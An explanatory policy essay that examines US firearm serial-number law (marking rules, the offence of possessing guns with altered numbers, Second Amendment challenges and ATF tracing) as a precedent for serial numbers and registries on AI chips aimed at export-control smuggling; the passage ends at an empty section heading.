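# Firearm serial numbers under the Gun Control Act of 1968 as a precedent for serial numbers on AI chips

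## Why compare AI chips with firearms?

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires every business with a federal licence to make or import firearms to mark each gun with a serial number it gives to no other gun. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) writes the marking rules. When police recover a gun, ATF can run a trace, which means using the serial number to follow the sales paperwork from the maker or importer to the first retail buyer. Knowingly dealing in a gun with a removed or altered serial number is a federal crime.

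Several proposals in AI governance would treat AI chips similarly. An AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, and a big data centre holds many thousands of them. The proposals aim to catch chips smuggled past US export controls, and to give governments a way to check on each other if they ever agree to limit AI development.

Tracking an item by serial number requires a mark on the item, a record linking the mark to a holder, and someone with the right to read both. A detective who finds a pistol with a legible serial number needs the seller's records to identify the owner. The number does not help if the shop lost those records, the buyer gave a false name, or the law keeps the detective from seeing them. Each requirement can fail even when the others are met, so a regulator could not use even an unforgeable identifier to locate a chip if no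 one had to report its sale.

### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs AI chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Packaging firms then mount the finished silicon together with its memory, and server builders install the packages in machines, often eight in each.

After that, chips reach customers by three routes, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, and some buy through a longer chain of distributors and resellers. Only a few distributors matter, chiefly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They rarely sell to the final customer, selling instead to many smaller resellers around the world. Jacob Feldgoise of the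 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that every one of these transactions is an opportunity for smuggling.

Legal responsibility also weakens along this chain. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips, meaning to send them to a forbidden buyer or place instead of the declared one. Warning signs in a deal create a duty to ask, so they cannot avoid knowledge by refusing to look. The foreign reseller is also liable, because US export law still applies to the chips abroad, but holding it to account is harder and may require an indictment and an extradition.

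The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is the agency in charge and already has partial records. Exporters give it quantities and end users when they apply for licences and report shipments. But as Avellar and Grunewald point out, those filings show the total a customer has received over the years, not what is in the customer's building today.

### Export controls and smuggling

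Governments that want to influence AI development have a practical reason to start with the hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that people can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, whereas sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects. Chips are also easy to count, large clusters are hard to hide, and a handful of companies control the key steps in chip production.

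The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds since October 2022. It widened the restrictions in October 2023 and has since both tightened and loosened them. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it lifted that restriction. In December 2025 the government allowed sales of the stronger H200 to China.

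The latest change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the parties meet certain reporting requirements. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. An H100 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*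 (2026) reports that, days after the rule took effect, Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List of restricted parties.

The most careful public estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Its median estimate is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, since many were newer and more powerful than the H100, and would be around a third of all the AI computing power in China.

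Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. First, it used indictments and press investigations to compile a database of alleged diversions, then discounted the total for doubtful allegations and scaled it up for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each might sell, then added an allowance for buyers who import without a broker. This gave a median of about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, though both calculations use some of the same press reports.

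The weak point of the estimate is how it scales up from known cases. Epoch AI assumed that roughly a quarter of diversion is discovered, a rate it took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it says it cannot tell from the evidence whether the true rate is 10 or 80 per cent. Two cases, one about servers from Super Micro and the other about Megaspeed, also make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total in the database.

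The dispute over Megaspeed is about how many of its chips can be accounted for. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request, found about 86,000, and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. A complete record of which numbered chips were in which building would have narrowed the dispute a great deal.

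Other evidence suggests that the smuggling problem is large but doesn't establish how large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz interprets this gap as a sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, and concede that trade statistics never match perfectly and that the customs category includes ordinary servers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, earlier gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, but stressed that this was an extrapolation from known cases (CNAS, 2025). In *After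 Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) notes that senators still had no figure for the size of the problem after Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026.

### Where the comparison comes from

Cullen O'Keefe, one of Sastry's co-authors, raised firearms as a possible model in a short forum post, *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*. He had in mind "stock and flow accounting", in which owners would tell regulators, accurately and in real time, who possesses which uniquely numbered chips, with penalties for undeclared or unauthorised transfers. He asked readers for historical parallels and offered five: fissile nuclear material and other weapons components, firearms, some financial instruments, automobiles, and real estate.

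O'Keefe also wrote that a useful parallel would ideally be a regime that tracks a physical object with economic importance and both civilian and military uses. The regime would require people to register current ownership and every transfer, and would penalise those who fail to. He warned that many of his own examples lack some of these traits.

Firearms are a good precedent in their physical traits but a poor one for registration. There is no federal register of current owners for most guns, though machine guns and a few other classes are registered under a separate 1934 law. A trace of an ordinary gun ends at the first retail buyer, and a later private sale may leave no federal record. Cars, with their state titles and plates, come closer to the accounting that O'Keefe described. The ordinary gun system is therefore a poor model for a live register of chips. It is a better model for a compulsory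 mark supported by scattered business records, which an agency consults after something has gone wrong.

The AI literature discusses chip registries more than it compares chips with guns. Sastry and colleagues include an international AI chip registry among four ways for governments to gain visibility into AI development, and such a registry needs a way to tell chips apart. Later work has discussed the identifiers and the records, and Congress has been negotiating a Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. Sastry and colleagues use uranium as their analogy, however, and devote an appendix to it. The AI literature mentions firearms but seldom goes further, so most lessons from gun law for chips have to be inferred from the firearm evidence rather than taken from an argument that some author has already made and defended.

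### The rival precedents

One reply to O'Keefe's post suggested looking at the goods on the US arms-export list, particularly aeroplanes and ship hulls. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a 2024 report by the AI policy research group Convergence Analysis, also took its two main precedents from export law. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require US manufacturers of military goods to register with the State Department and get approval before exporting them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad if their makers relied on certain American technology, software or equipment.

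There is a strong case for preferring export law to gun law as a precedent. Export law addresses the main concern behind the chip proposals, that a controlled item will reach a foreign user, and it binds companies, whereas gun law has to cover millions of private buyers. The foreign direct product rule also gives the United States jurisdiction over a chip that a Taiwanese foundry made and a Malaysian firm bought, a situation gun law never had to cover. BIS already applies such a rule to AI chips, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 changes kept its worldwide scope.

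Convergence Analysis acknowledged that it had found no existing US requirement to report sales between foreign organisations, although American organisations already have to report transfers of certain military items. The government could create such a requirement by threatening to cut off firms that refused to report, but this would cause a dispute with allies over American surveillance. Convergence Analysis also doubted that BIS had the money to enforce a registry. The 2026 rule fills a small part of the reporting gap, because the exemption for US-owned buyers in the five listed countries requires re-exporters, as well as the original exporter, to report.

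Export law lacks a long public history of people tampering with serial numbers. An export licence authorises a quantity of goods for a named party, so an inspector who counts the right number of boxes may still be looking at the wrong ones. Gun law has dealt with individually numbered objects for more than half a century. In that time, criminals have filed numbers off, dealers have lost records, laboratories have tried to restore the numbers, and ATF has had to trace guns from whatever information was left. A chip registry could reasonably base its jurisdiction on export law and its expectations about marks and paperwork on the experience with guns.

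### Where guns and chips differ

In some ways, chips look easier to register than guns. Convergence Analysis thought the government could get new chips registered by working with two or three firms, since Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips. The United States has thousands of licensed gun makers, and a private person can build a gun at home. American civilians own hundreds of millions of guns, one or a few each, while companies and governments buy AI chips in bulk. A chip registry would therefore consist mostly of business records, which raises fewer worries about personal privacy and more about trade secrets.

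An AI chip costs far more than a common handgun, which both helps and hinders the use of serial numbers. Megaspeed's reported imports were worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per chip including its share of the server, while the handgun costs hundreds of dollars. At the chip's price, a maker can afford a secure identifier and an auditor can afford to check it. But a smuggler can also afford to defeat it, especially since Epoch AI notes that chips on the Chinese grey market may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

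Unlike a gun, which works anywhere and can lie in a drawer for decades, an AI chip is useless without electricity and cooling, and for large jobs it needs fast links to thousands of others. Investigators can therefore check for these facilities as well as the serial number. Grunewald mentions a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred in total. This check does not work on chips in a crate or a warehouse. Remote use is another difficulty, with no real counterpart among guns, because a chip can stay at its declared address, with its number intact and its paperwork in order, while a customer in Shanghai uses it over the internet. A serial number cannot reveal such use, which the new BIS rule addresses directly.

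The hardest difference to address is how much of the chip trade happens abroad. The law on gun markings works mainly within the United States, where ATF can demand records from the businesses it licenses and can usually finish a trace using American records. Most AI chips from American designers are made abroad, and many go from one foreign company to another without passing through the United States. Tracing a resold chip would often require foreign companies' records, which Avellar and Grunewald think may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

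## What does US law require of a firearm's serial number?

### The law before 1968

American gun makers put serial numbers on many of their products before federal law required it, mainly for their own records. The numbers were not always unique, since a company that made both pistols and shotguns could use the same number on one of each. The National Firearms Act of 1934 was probably the first federal law to require numbers on a class of guns, according to Vasquez, a former ATF official, in *Firearms Serialization and Marking Requirements*. The Act required a number on every weapon registered under it, such as a machine gun, a silencer or a sawn-off shotgun.

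The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 covered ordinary guns. A 1958 change to its regulations required makers and importers to put a name and a serial number on their guns, but Vasquez lists several gaps. Shotguns and .22-calibre rifles needed no number. Makers could repeat a number and put it on any part of the gun. If it was on the barrel, an owner could remove the barrel and throw it away without penalty.

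The rules for machine guns and the other registered weapons have stayed stricter than those for ordinary guns. The U.S. Code's *Identification of firearms*, in the version that Congress enacted in 1968, requires "anyone making" such a weapon, whether or not that person is in business, to mark it with a number that people cannot readily remove or alter. Anyone who possesses such a weapon without a number must mark it with one that the government assigns.

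### What the 1968 Act added

Congress closed most of the gaps for ordinary guns with section 923(i) of the *Gun Control Act of 1968*. As passed, it requires licensed importers and manufacturers to identify each firearm "by means of a serial number engraved or cast on the receiver or frame". Shotguns and small rifles now needed numbers too, and makers could no longer choose which part to mark. Congress left the details to the Treasury, which then housed ATF, and the Attorney General is now responsible for them. For example, ATF's regulations, not the statute, ban giving two guns the same number.

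The Act opens with a statement of purpose that has affected how ATF uses this power. Congress wanted to help police fight crime, but it also said it did not want to put "undue or unnecessary" burdens on law-abiding gun owners, and it limited the regulations to what was "reasonably necessary". ATF therefore had to weigh the benefit of a better mark against its cost.

Licensed businesses must put a serial number on a gun when they make or import it. Congress did not require owners to number the guns they already had. ATF's online answer *Are firearms that were made prior to the Gun Control Act* confirms that older guns need no number unless someone remanufactured them after 22 October 1968, the date of enactment. Guns made in or before 1898 are antiques and mostly fall outside the legal definition of a firearm. Unnumbered guns from before 1968 have therefore stayed in lawful circulation. A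 new marking rule for chips would raise the same question about chips already sold, but those chips would go out of use sooner, because an AI chip becomes obsolete within years, while a well-kept rifle can work for a century.

### The part that counts as the gun

The frame of a handgun, or the receiver of a rifle or shotgun, holds the firing mechanism, and the other parts attach to it. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 44—Firearms* (2011) list "the frame or receiver" as a firearm in its own right, but not a barrel or a trigger. A business that makes and sells bare frames must therefore number them as if they were complete guns.

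Gun makers were among the first manufacturers to use interchangeable parts, so an owner can replace almost any component of a modern gun. If the number were on a part that people often replace, a gun could lose its number and remain in use, as it could under the 1958 regulation. Marking every part is possible but laborious. Vasquez notes that Springfield Armory tried to mark all the lock pieces and barrels of its muskets in the 1770s, gave up, and resumed only after 1812. Congress instead chose one part to carry the number and legally defined that part as a firearm.

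This works well when a gun has one obvious body, but some designs divide the frame into several pieces. In 2022, ATF amended its marking rule, *Identification of firearms and armor piercing ammunition by licensed manufacturers*, to cover these designs. On a handgun, the maker must mark the outermost piece that houses the hammer, striker or equivalent part. On a long gun, the maker must mark the outermost piece that houses the part sealing the breech, the rear end of the barrel. If two pieces house the part equally, such as the left and right halves of a shell, both must carry the same number.

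No one may then swap the marked piece for another, except that the original manufacturer may supply a replacement with the same number if it first destroys the old piece or directly supervises its destruction. This exception does not cover weapons regulated by the 1934 Act. It allows repairs without leaving two pieces with the same number in circulation, since a spare frame with a valid number would make it easy to disguise a second gun.

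ATF also lets makers of designs from before 24 August 2022 keep marking the same part until they change how the frame or receiver works. New paint, a new stock or a new barrel does not count as such a change. The 2022 amendments also covered kits for building guns at home, and the Supreme Court upheld them by seven votes to two, as Whitehurst reported in *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks*.

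Some manufacturers buy receivers that another company has already numbered. Because section 923(i) applies to every licensed manufacturer, many of these buyers used to add a second number. Vasquez warns that the extra numbers could make a gun harder to trace. ATF responded by letting the later company adopt the original number. An importer that receives two guns with the same foreign number may also keep that number if it adds letters or digits to tell the guns apart.

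Regulators would have to make similar choices for AI chips. A chip package can hold several pieces of silicon. It usually sits on a circuit board that has its own number, and a repairer can replace the board. A rule that required "a serial number on each chip" without naming the part would have the same weakness as the 1958 regulation.

### How deep should the number be?

For more than thirty years after the Act, ATF set no minimum size or depth for serial numbers. Its regulation required a legible and conspicuous number that was "not susceptible of being readily obliterated, altered, or removed", and each maker decided what that meant. *Identification Markings Placed on Firearms*, ATF's final rule of August 2001, reports that dealers copied tiny or uneven numbers wrongly into their records, that police misread worn ones and sent ATF the wrong number to trace, and that criminals could easily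 remove numbers that were very lightly stamped.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Gun Policy and Research told ATF that serial numbers were commonly obliterated. Baltimore police recovered almost 3,700 crime guns in 1998, and 15 per cent of them had obliterated numbers. The Center's estimates for the whole country ranged from 9 to 20 per cent.

In June 1999 ATF proposed a minimum depth of .005 inch (0.13 mm) for all required markings and a minimum height of 3/32 inch (2.4 mm) for serial numbers. It did not propose a minimum height for the other markings, such as the model and the maker's name, because they would not all have fit on a handgun. Of the 18 comments on the proposal, 14 dealt with the depth, and 11 of those opposed the proposed minimum.

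The industry's main objection was that its machines could not mark numbers .005 inch deep. Most big manufacturers rolled their numbers into the metal under pressure. Their trade association, the Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute, calculated that a single character of the proposed size would need three-quarters of a ton of force in mild steel and one ton in medium steel. It warned that more pressure could deform the barrel or receiver and make the gun unsafe. Other companies burned their numbers in with lasers, most of which could not reach that depth either.

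Thompson/Center Arms, a maker of sporting guns, gave the most detailed cost estimate. It was stamping serial numbers .003 inch deep with a 4,000-pound press. To reach .005 inch, it would need a ten-ton press for $10,000, a new stamp for $8,000, $35,000 of engineering work and $20,000 of changes to its finishing process. New inspection tools and other items brought the estimated start-up cost to $100,000. The company also expected to spend $50,000 more each year, mostly because deeper stamping pushes up more metal around the characters that workers must smooth away. It made about 20,000 receivers a year, so the recurring cost would be about $2.50 a gun. Browning and the U.S. Repeating Arms Company together estimated well over $100,000 for new tooling and for spare parts they could no longer use.

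The height of the characters was also disputed. A small manufacturer said that 1/16 inch was a standard size for metalworking stamps and 3/32 inch was not, and that non-standard tools would cost at least twenty times as much. Colt's said that its existing equipment could reliably produce 1/16-inch characters. The Canadian Firearms Registry worried that even 3/32 inch was small enough to cause more clerical errors.

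ATF sided with the manufacturers on both points. The final rule, in force since 30 January 2002, requires serial numbers to be 1/16 inch (1.6 mm) high and .003 inch (about 0.08 mm) deep, slightly less than the thickness of a sheet of office paper. Inspectors measure the depth from the flat surface of the metal and ignore any ridges around the characters. The 2022 amendment did not change either figure.

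ATF first proposed a minimum depth of .005 inch to identify guns properly, but two years later it called .003 inch the minimum necessary for that purpose. Comments on the proposal had changed its view of what the industry could afford, and it adopted the depth that most manufacturers said they could already reach. Its explanation cites no test of how much longer a number .005 inch deep would withstand a file or a grinder.

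The rule still gave inspectors something to measure and ruled out the worst marks, including some stamped numbers so shallow that a penknife could scratch them off. But the minimum depth of .003 inch is not a finding about how much protection a serial number needs. If chip regulators consult manufacturers in the same way, they should also expect a standard close to existing practice, unless they bring their own evidence about what an attacker can do.

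### Stamps, lasers and plastic frames

The commenters also disagreed about how makers should apply the number. The Johns Hopkins centre wanted ATF to accept only compression stamping, because it thought cast and etched numbers were too easy to remove. The International Association of Chiefs of Police similarly complained that laser-etched numbers were much easier to obliterate than stamped ones.

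ATF replied that it had no power to ban either method, which only Congress could do. The statute allows engraving and casting, and ATF counted laser etching as engraving because a dictionary defined "engrave" to include "etch". The centre's request looks odder still because section 923(i) mentions engraving and casting but not stamping, which ATF had added by regulation. The wording chosen in 1968, long before laser engraving was common in gun factories, thus limited what ATF could require three decades later.

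ATF was more candid in its second reply, saying that "all markings can be removed" by someone who makes a deliberate effort. It was more concerned about numbers that would wear away in normal use or disappear when an owner had the gun blued or plated. It also argued that the marking method matters less than the critics thought, because depth, size and material all affect how long a number lasts. A deep cast number, for example, can be harder to remove than a shallow stamped one.

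Serial numbers are comparatively easy to remove from plastic and from soft metals such as aluminium and zinc alloys. ATF therefore required makers of guns with plastic frames to put the number on a steel plate embedded in the plastic. The plate made the number harder to erase and left the rest of the frame unchanged.

The marking rule protects against wear, careless handling and casual tampering. It was not meant to stop a determined person with a power tool, which limits its value as a model for tamper-resistant chips. Grinding off the number usually leaves visible damage, though, and Congress made use of this by punishing people who possess such a gun.

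### The offence of having an altered gun

Section 922(k) originally made it a crime to transport, ship or receive a gun across state or national borders if someone had removed, obliterated or altered the maker's or importer's serial number. In 1990, Congress also made it a crime to possess such a gun if it had ever crossed a state or national border. A pistol made in Connecticut and sold in Ohio meets that condition, even if its owner never takes it out of the house.

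The section does not separately list the act of filing off a number, though the equivalent provision for machine guns and other registered weapons does. Someone who files off a number usually still breaks the law by possessing the gun afterwards. Vasquez warns gunsmiths about this, because some have polished a number off or moved it for convenience during a repair. They risk prosecution, and the customer loses the gun. Carolina Journal's *Full 4th Circuit will hear case involving prohibition of guns* quotes a brief in which a group of attorneys general counted 41 states with similar laws of their own. Some of these laws ban possession, while others ban the obliteration itself.

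To convict someone under section 922(k), prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly possessed the gun and knew that its serial number had been removed, obliterated or altered, as the Fourth Circuit explains in *United States v. Randy Price* (2024). A person who inherits a pistol and never notices that its number is scratched is not guilty. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused did the damage or planned another crime. The owner of a pre-1968 gun that never had a number is not guilty either, because there was no number to remove.

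In 1968 Congress set a maximum of five years in prison for breaking any provision of the new chapter. Sentences can be much lighter. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of New York reported in *New York City Man Sentenced for Possessing a Handgun* that a 23-year-old received three years' probation and 50 hours of community service for possessing a handgun with an obliterated serial number.

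The possession offence is probably the part of gun law easiest for a chip regulator to copy. Under current export controls, investigators who find a suspicious chip abroad must generally work out how it got there and who knew. An offence modelled on section 922(k) would let them act on the chip's missing or altered serial number. They would still have to prove that the buyer knew about the alteration, which would be harder if it were in firmware that the buyer never sees.

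### When is a number "altered"?

People who deface a gun's serial number often do it badly, for example by leaving some digits readable or missing a second copy elsewhere on the gun. Appeals courts have mostly dealt with these cases when reviewing sentences. The federal sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of prison terms, add four levels to the seriousness of a gun offence if the gun has a defaced number. Until November 2024 the test was whether the firearm "had an altered or obliterated serial number". The decisions interpret that older wording and do not bind a court applying section 922(k), but the section uses the same key words.

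The four-level increase raised the recommended range from 46–57 months to 70–87 months in *United States v. Charles Sands* (2020), according to Midpage's summary of the case. The trial judge had applied the increase even though he found that the scratched number on Sands's pistol was harder to read but still readable. The Sixth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, sent the case back, holding that a number a person can still read with the naked eye is neither altered nor obliterated. According to Midpage's summary of Sands's second appeal, also titled *United States v. Charles Sands*, the judge had first worked from magnified photographs. When he examined the gun itself, he found the number unreadable in two of its three locations and imposed the increase again.

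The Second Circuit's *United States v. St. Hilaire* (2020) adopted the same test a few months after the first Sands ruling. New York police stopped Robert St. Hilaire after a car accident and found a Taurus pistol with its serial number in three places. One copy was slightly scratched but clear, another was mostly legible, and the third was so badly scored that the trial judge could not read it. The police worked out the full number and checked it against a database of lost and stolen guns. St. Hilaire argued that a gun was still traceable if the police could read its number.

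The court rejected this argument and held that one illegible copy is enough, as five other appeals courts had already decided. Because gun parts are interchangeable, an owner can remove the part with the legible number and leave the part with the illegible one. In the court's words, such a gun is "just a swap or two away from being untraceable". An illegible copy also prevents an investigator from comparing the numbers to check that all the parts belong together. Under this ruling, defacing a number on the slide can add years to a sentence, although ATF's marking rule requires the number only on the frame.

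Courts disagreed for almost two decades about how much damage counts as altering a serial number. In 2005 the Ninth Circuit said in *United States v. Carter* that a number is altered if a change makes accurate information "less accessible". The Fourth Circuit said in *United States v. Timothy Harris* (2013) that a number can be altered if it is less legible but not illegible. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits went further and upheld longer sentences over numbers that were scratched but readable. The Second Circuit pointed out that the numbers in *Carter* and *Harris* were in fact unreadable, as was one digit in an earlier First Circuit case, *Adams*, which could have been a 3 or a 5. A test of whether the number is readable to the naked eye would have produced the same result in all three cases.

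The looser test had some support in the statute's text, because the word "obliterated" seemed to add nothing if "altered" already meant illegible. The Second Circuit replied that the two words can overlap, since a person may alter a number by obliterating one digit. It preferred the naked-eye test because a police officer can apply it in the street and a judge can apply it in court, and because it spares people whose guns were accidentally damaged. The looser test was better suited to deterrence, since people could be punished under it for trying and failing to deface a number. An officer may also record a scratched number wrongly if it is legible but hard to read.

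The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, ended the disagreement by choosing the naked-eye test. Since 1 November 2024, the four-level increase has depended on whether the change left the original information "illegible or unrecognizable to the unaided eye". The amendment did not change section 922(k), where "altered" is still undefined.

Neither of the courts' tests clearly covered skilful forgery. Someone who adds a stroke to turn a 1 into a 7 leaves a number that is legible but false. The Second Circuit acknowledged this and suggested that the original number would then be illegible, but did not have to decide the point. It also left open whether a number counts as obliterated if a laboratory can still recover it. The 2024 wording appears to cover both cases, because the test is whether the unaided eye can make out the original information. Forgery is likely to matter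 more for chips than for guns, because a smuggler who can rewrite a digital identifier has good reason to insert a plausible number instead of leaving a blank.

### Does the Second Amendment protect such guns?

The biggest challenge to section 922(k) came from the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. Courts had previously weighed a gun law's benefits against its burden on the right to bear arms. Under *Bruen*, if the text of the Second Amendment covers what a person is doing, the government must show that the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. The government can therefore no longer justify the law just by showing that serial numbers help the police.

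In October 2022 Judge Joseph Goodwin dismissed a section 922(k) charge against Randy Price and held the provision unconstitutional. Police had found a handgun with an obliterated serial number in Price's car during a traffic stop in West Virginia. According to FindLaw's summary, Goodwin reasoned that no one had to put serial numbers on guns when the states ratified the Second Amendment, and that the ban was more than a regulation of commerce. He gave the example of a law-abiding man who removes the number from his own gun with no ill intent and leaves the gun to his daughter, who displays it in his memory. Both would be criminals under section 922(k), even though the gun was lawful when he bought it.

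The government appealed, arguing in the *Opening Brief of the United States* (2022) that the Amendment does not protect weapons that law-abiding people do not typically have for lawful purposes. The full Fourth Circuit heard the case and, in August 2024, reversed Judge Goodwin by thirteen votes to two. Nine judges joined the majority opinion.

The Fourth Circuit accepted the government's argument. It could think of no common-sense reason for a law-abiding person to prefer a gun with an obliterated number, and Price offered no evidence that such people do. It also cited ATF data showing that fewer than 3 per cent of the guns police submitted for tracing between 2017 and 2021 had obliterated numbers. The majority inferred that if such guns are rare even among criminals, who have a reason to want them, they cannot be common among everyone else.

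The strongest point on the other side came from Judge Richardson's dissent, which argued that a serial number has no effect on how a gun shoots, so a pistol without one is still a pistol, which the Supreme Court has called the quintessential weapon of self-defence. The majority replied that a feature can affect what people use a gun for without affecting how it fires, and that a missing number makes a gun better for evading the police. Judge Quattlebaum agreed with the result but not with the statistical argument, and called the step from rare criminal use to rare lawful use "a stretch". He was right to be wary, because the tracing data describe guns that police chose to submit, and officers may see little point in submitting a gun with no number. The conclusion rests on the absence of any obvious lawful reason to want such a gun.

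The Supreme Court declined to hear Price's case in 2025. In November of that year, the Second Circuit also upheld section 922(k) in *United States of America v. Gomez* (2025). It relied partly on the same ground and partly on the reasoning that the law stops no one from having any type of gun, because the same model with its number intact works identically. Adam Gomez cited the Supreme Court's ruling that a city could not ban handguns merely because residents could still own rifles. The Second Circuit answered that a rifle differs from a handgun in size and handling, whereas a serial number is a "nonfunctional feature".

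The Seventh Circuit reached the same result in January 2026 for different reasons. Jose Reyna had scratched the serial number off a pistol he kept to protect his drug business. In *United States of America v. Jose Reyna*, published by FindLaw, the court doubted that the text of the Second Amendment alone excluded his gun, so it turned to history. Judge Diane Sykes, identified as the opinion's author in Bloomberg Law's *Ban on Firearms With Obliterated Serial Numbers Upheld on Appeal* (2026), found no early equivalent of the serial number but found that governments had counted and marked guns. Colonial officials went from house to house listing weapons, and George Washington ordered an insignia on army equipment to deter theft.

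Her closest example is a Massachusetts law of 1805. Inspectors had to test musket and pistol barrels and stamp those that passed with their initials and the year, "so deeply impressed" that no one could erase the marks. Anyone who forged or altered a stamp faced a fine of $20 to $50. Massachusetts regulated the depth of gun markings almost two centuries before ATF did, though it set no specific depth. The court conceded that the comparison is loose. A proof mark showed that a barrel was safe to fire, but it could not identify a particular gun, because every barrel an inspector passed in a given year could carry the same mark.

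Three appeals courts have upheld section 922(k) in published opinions since *Bruen*, and none has struck it down. The law on parts that never had a number is less settled. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit ordered further analysis of Colorado's ban on them (The Gazette, *10th Circuit orders second look at challenge to Colorado 'ghost gun' law*, 2026). The Supreme Court has also agreed to decide whether the Second Amendment protects AR-15 rifles (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026*, 2026). A ruling that redefines which weapons are in "common use" could weaken the reasoning in *Price* and part of that in *Gomez*. It would affect *Reyna* less, because *Reyna* rests on history. Chip owners could not raise a Second Amendment defence, since the Amendment protects only arms.

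## How does a serial number lead to a buyer, and how often does it work?

ATF has traced guns since 1972 through its National Tracing Center, which follows a gun's sales records from one business to the next.

### Following one trace

To trace a gun, police send the centre its serial number, maker, model and calibre, and the importer's name if the gun is foreign. The serial number alone is not enough, because two makers can use the same one. Most requests now come through a website called eTrace, which checks the details as an officer enters them.

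The centre's staff then compare the description with reference tables of known guns. About 30 per cent of the descriptions are wrong, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023), and staff can correct most of them. Next they look for the gun in data ATF already holds, such as earlier traces, reports of thefts from dealers, and the files of dealers that have closed. A match can save them from contacting each company in turn.

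If they find no match, they ask the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler received the gun. The wholesaler identifies the shop, and the shop finds the form for the sale, which names the buyer. Since 1994 the law has given each company 24 hours to answer. ATF can order a company that fails to answer to hand over three years of records and then send new ones every month, but it has not had to since 2002.

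Some large companies have automated their part of the process through a free service called NTC Connect. ATF staff enter a serial number and see where the company sent that gun, while the records stay with the company. ATF staff used the service more than 310,000 times in 2021.

### Where the trail ends

Traces normally stop at the first retail buyer because federal law requires only licensed businesses to keep sales records. An unlicensed person who is not in the business of selling guns does not have to record a sale, even at a gun show.

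ATF can trace a resold gun further if it returns to a licensed dealer. A pawnbroker who takes in a used pistol must record it and, later, its next buyer. But ATF has to know which pawnbroker to ask, since the maker's records lead only to the first shop. It therefore collects lists of used guns from some dealers, including those with at least 25 guns traced in the previous year that police had recovered within three years of sale. These lists give serial numbers but not buyers' names. A newer programme to find resold guns helped with 31,672 traces in 2021, or 5.6 per cent of requests.

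A trace can also end with a theft report instead of a buyer, because dealers must report stolen or missing guns within 48 hours. ATF linked 14,605 of the guns it traced between 2017 and 2021 to thefts and losses from dealers or shipments, according to *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024). These incidents are a small fraction of all gun thefts in the country. If a burglar takes a pistol from a house, the trace still leads to the person who first bought it.

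The first buyer is therefore seldom the person police are looking for. In ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, which covers 2022 and 2023, the buyer was also the person found with the gun in 12.8 per cent of successful traces. They were different people in 55.8 per cent, and in the other 31.4 per cent police had not linked anyone to the gun. Excluding that last group, the buyer still had the gun in fewer than one case in five. One person interviewed by WUTC radio (2013) called a quick match between buyer and suspect "winning the trace lottery". More often, a detective gets someone to interview from the trace, who may have sold the gun years ago or may have a reason to lie about it.

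### The records behind a trace

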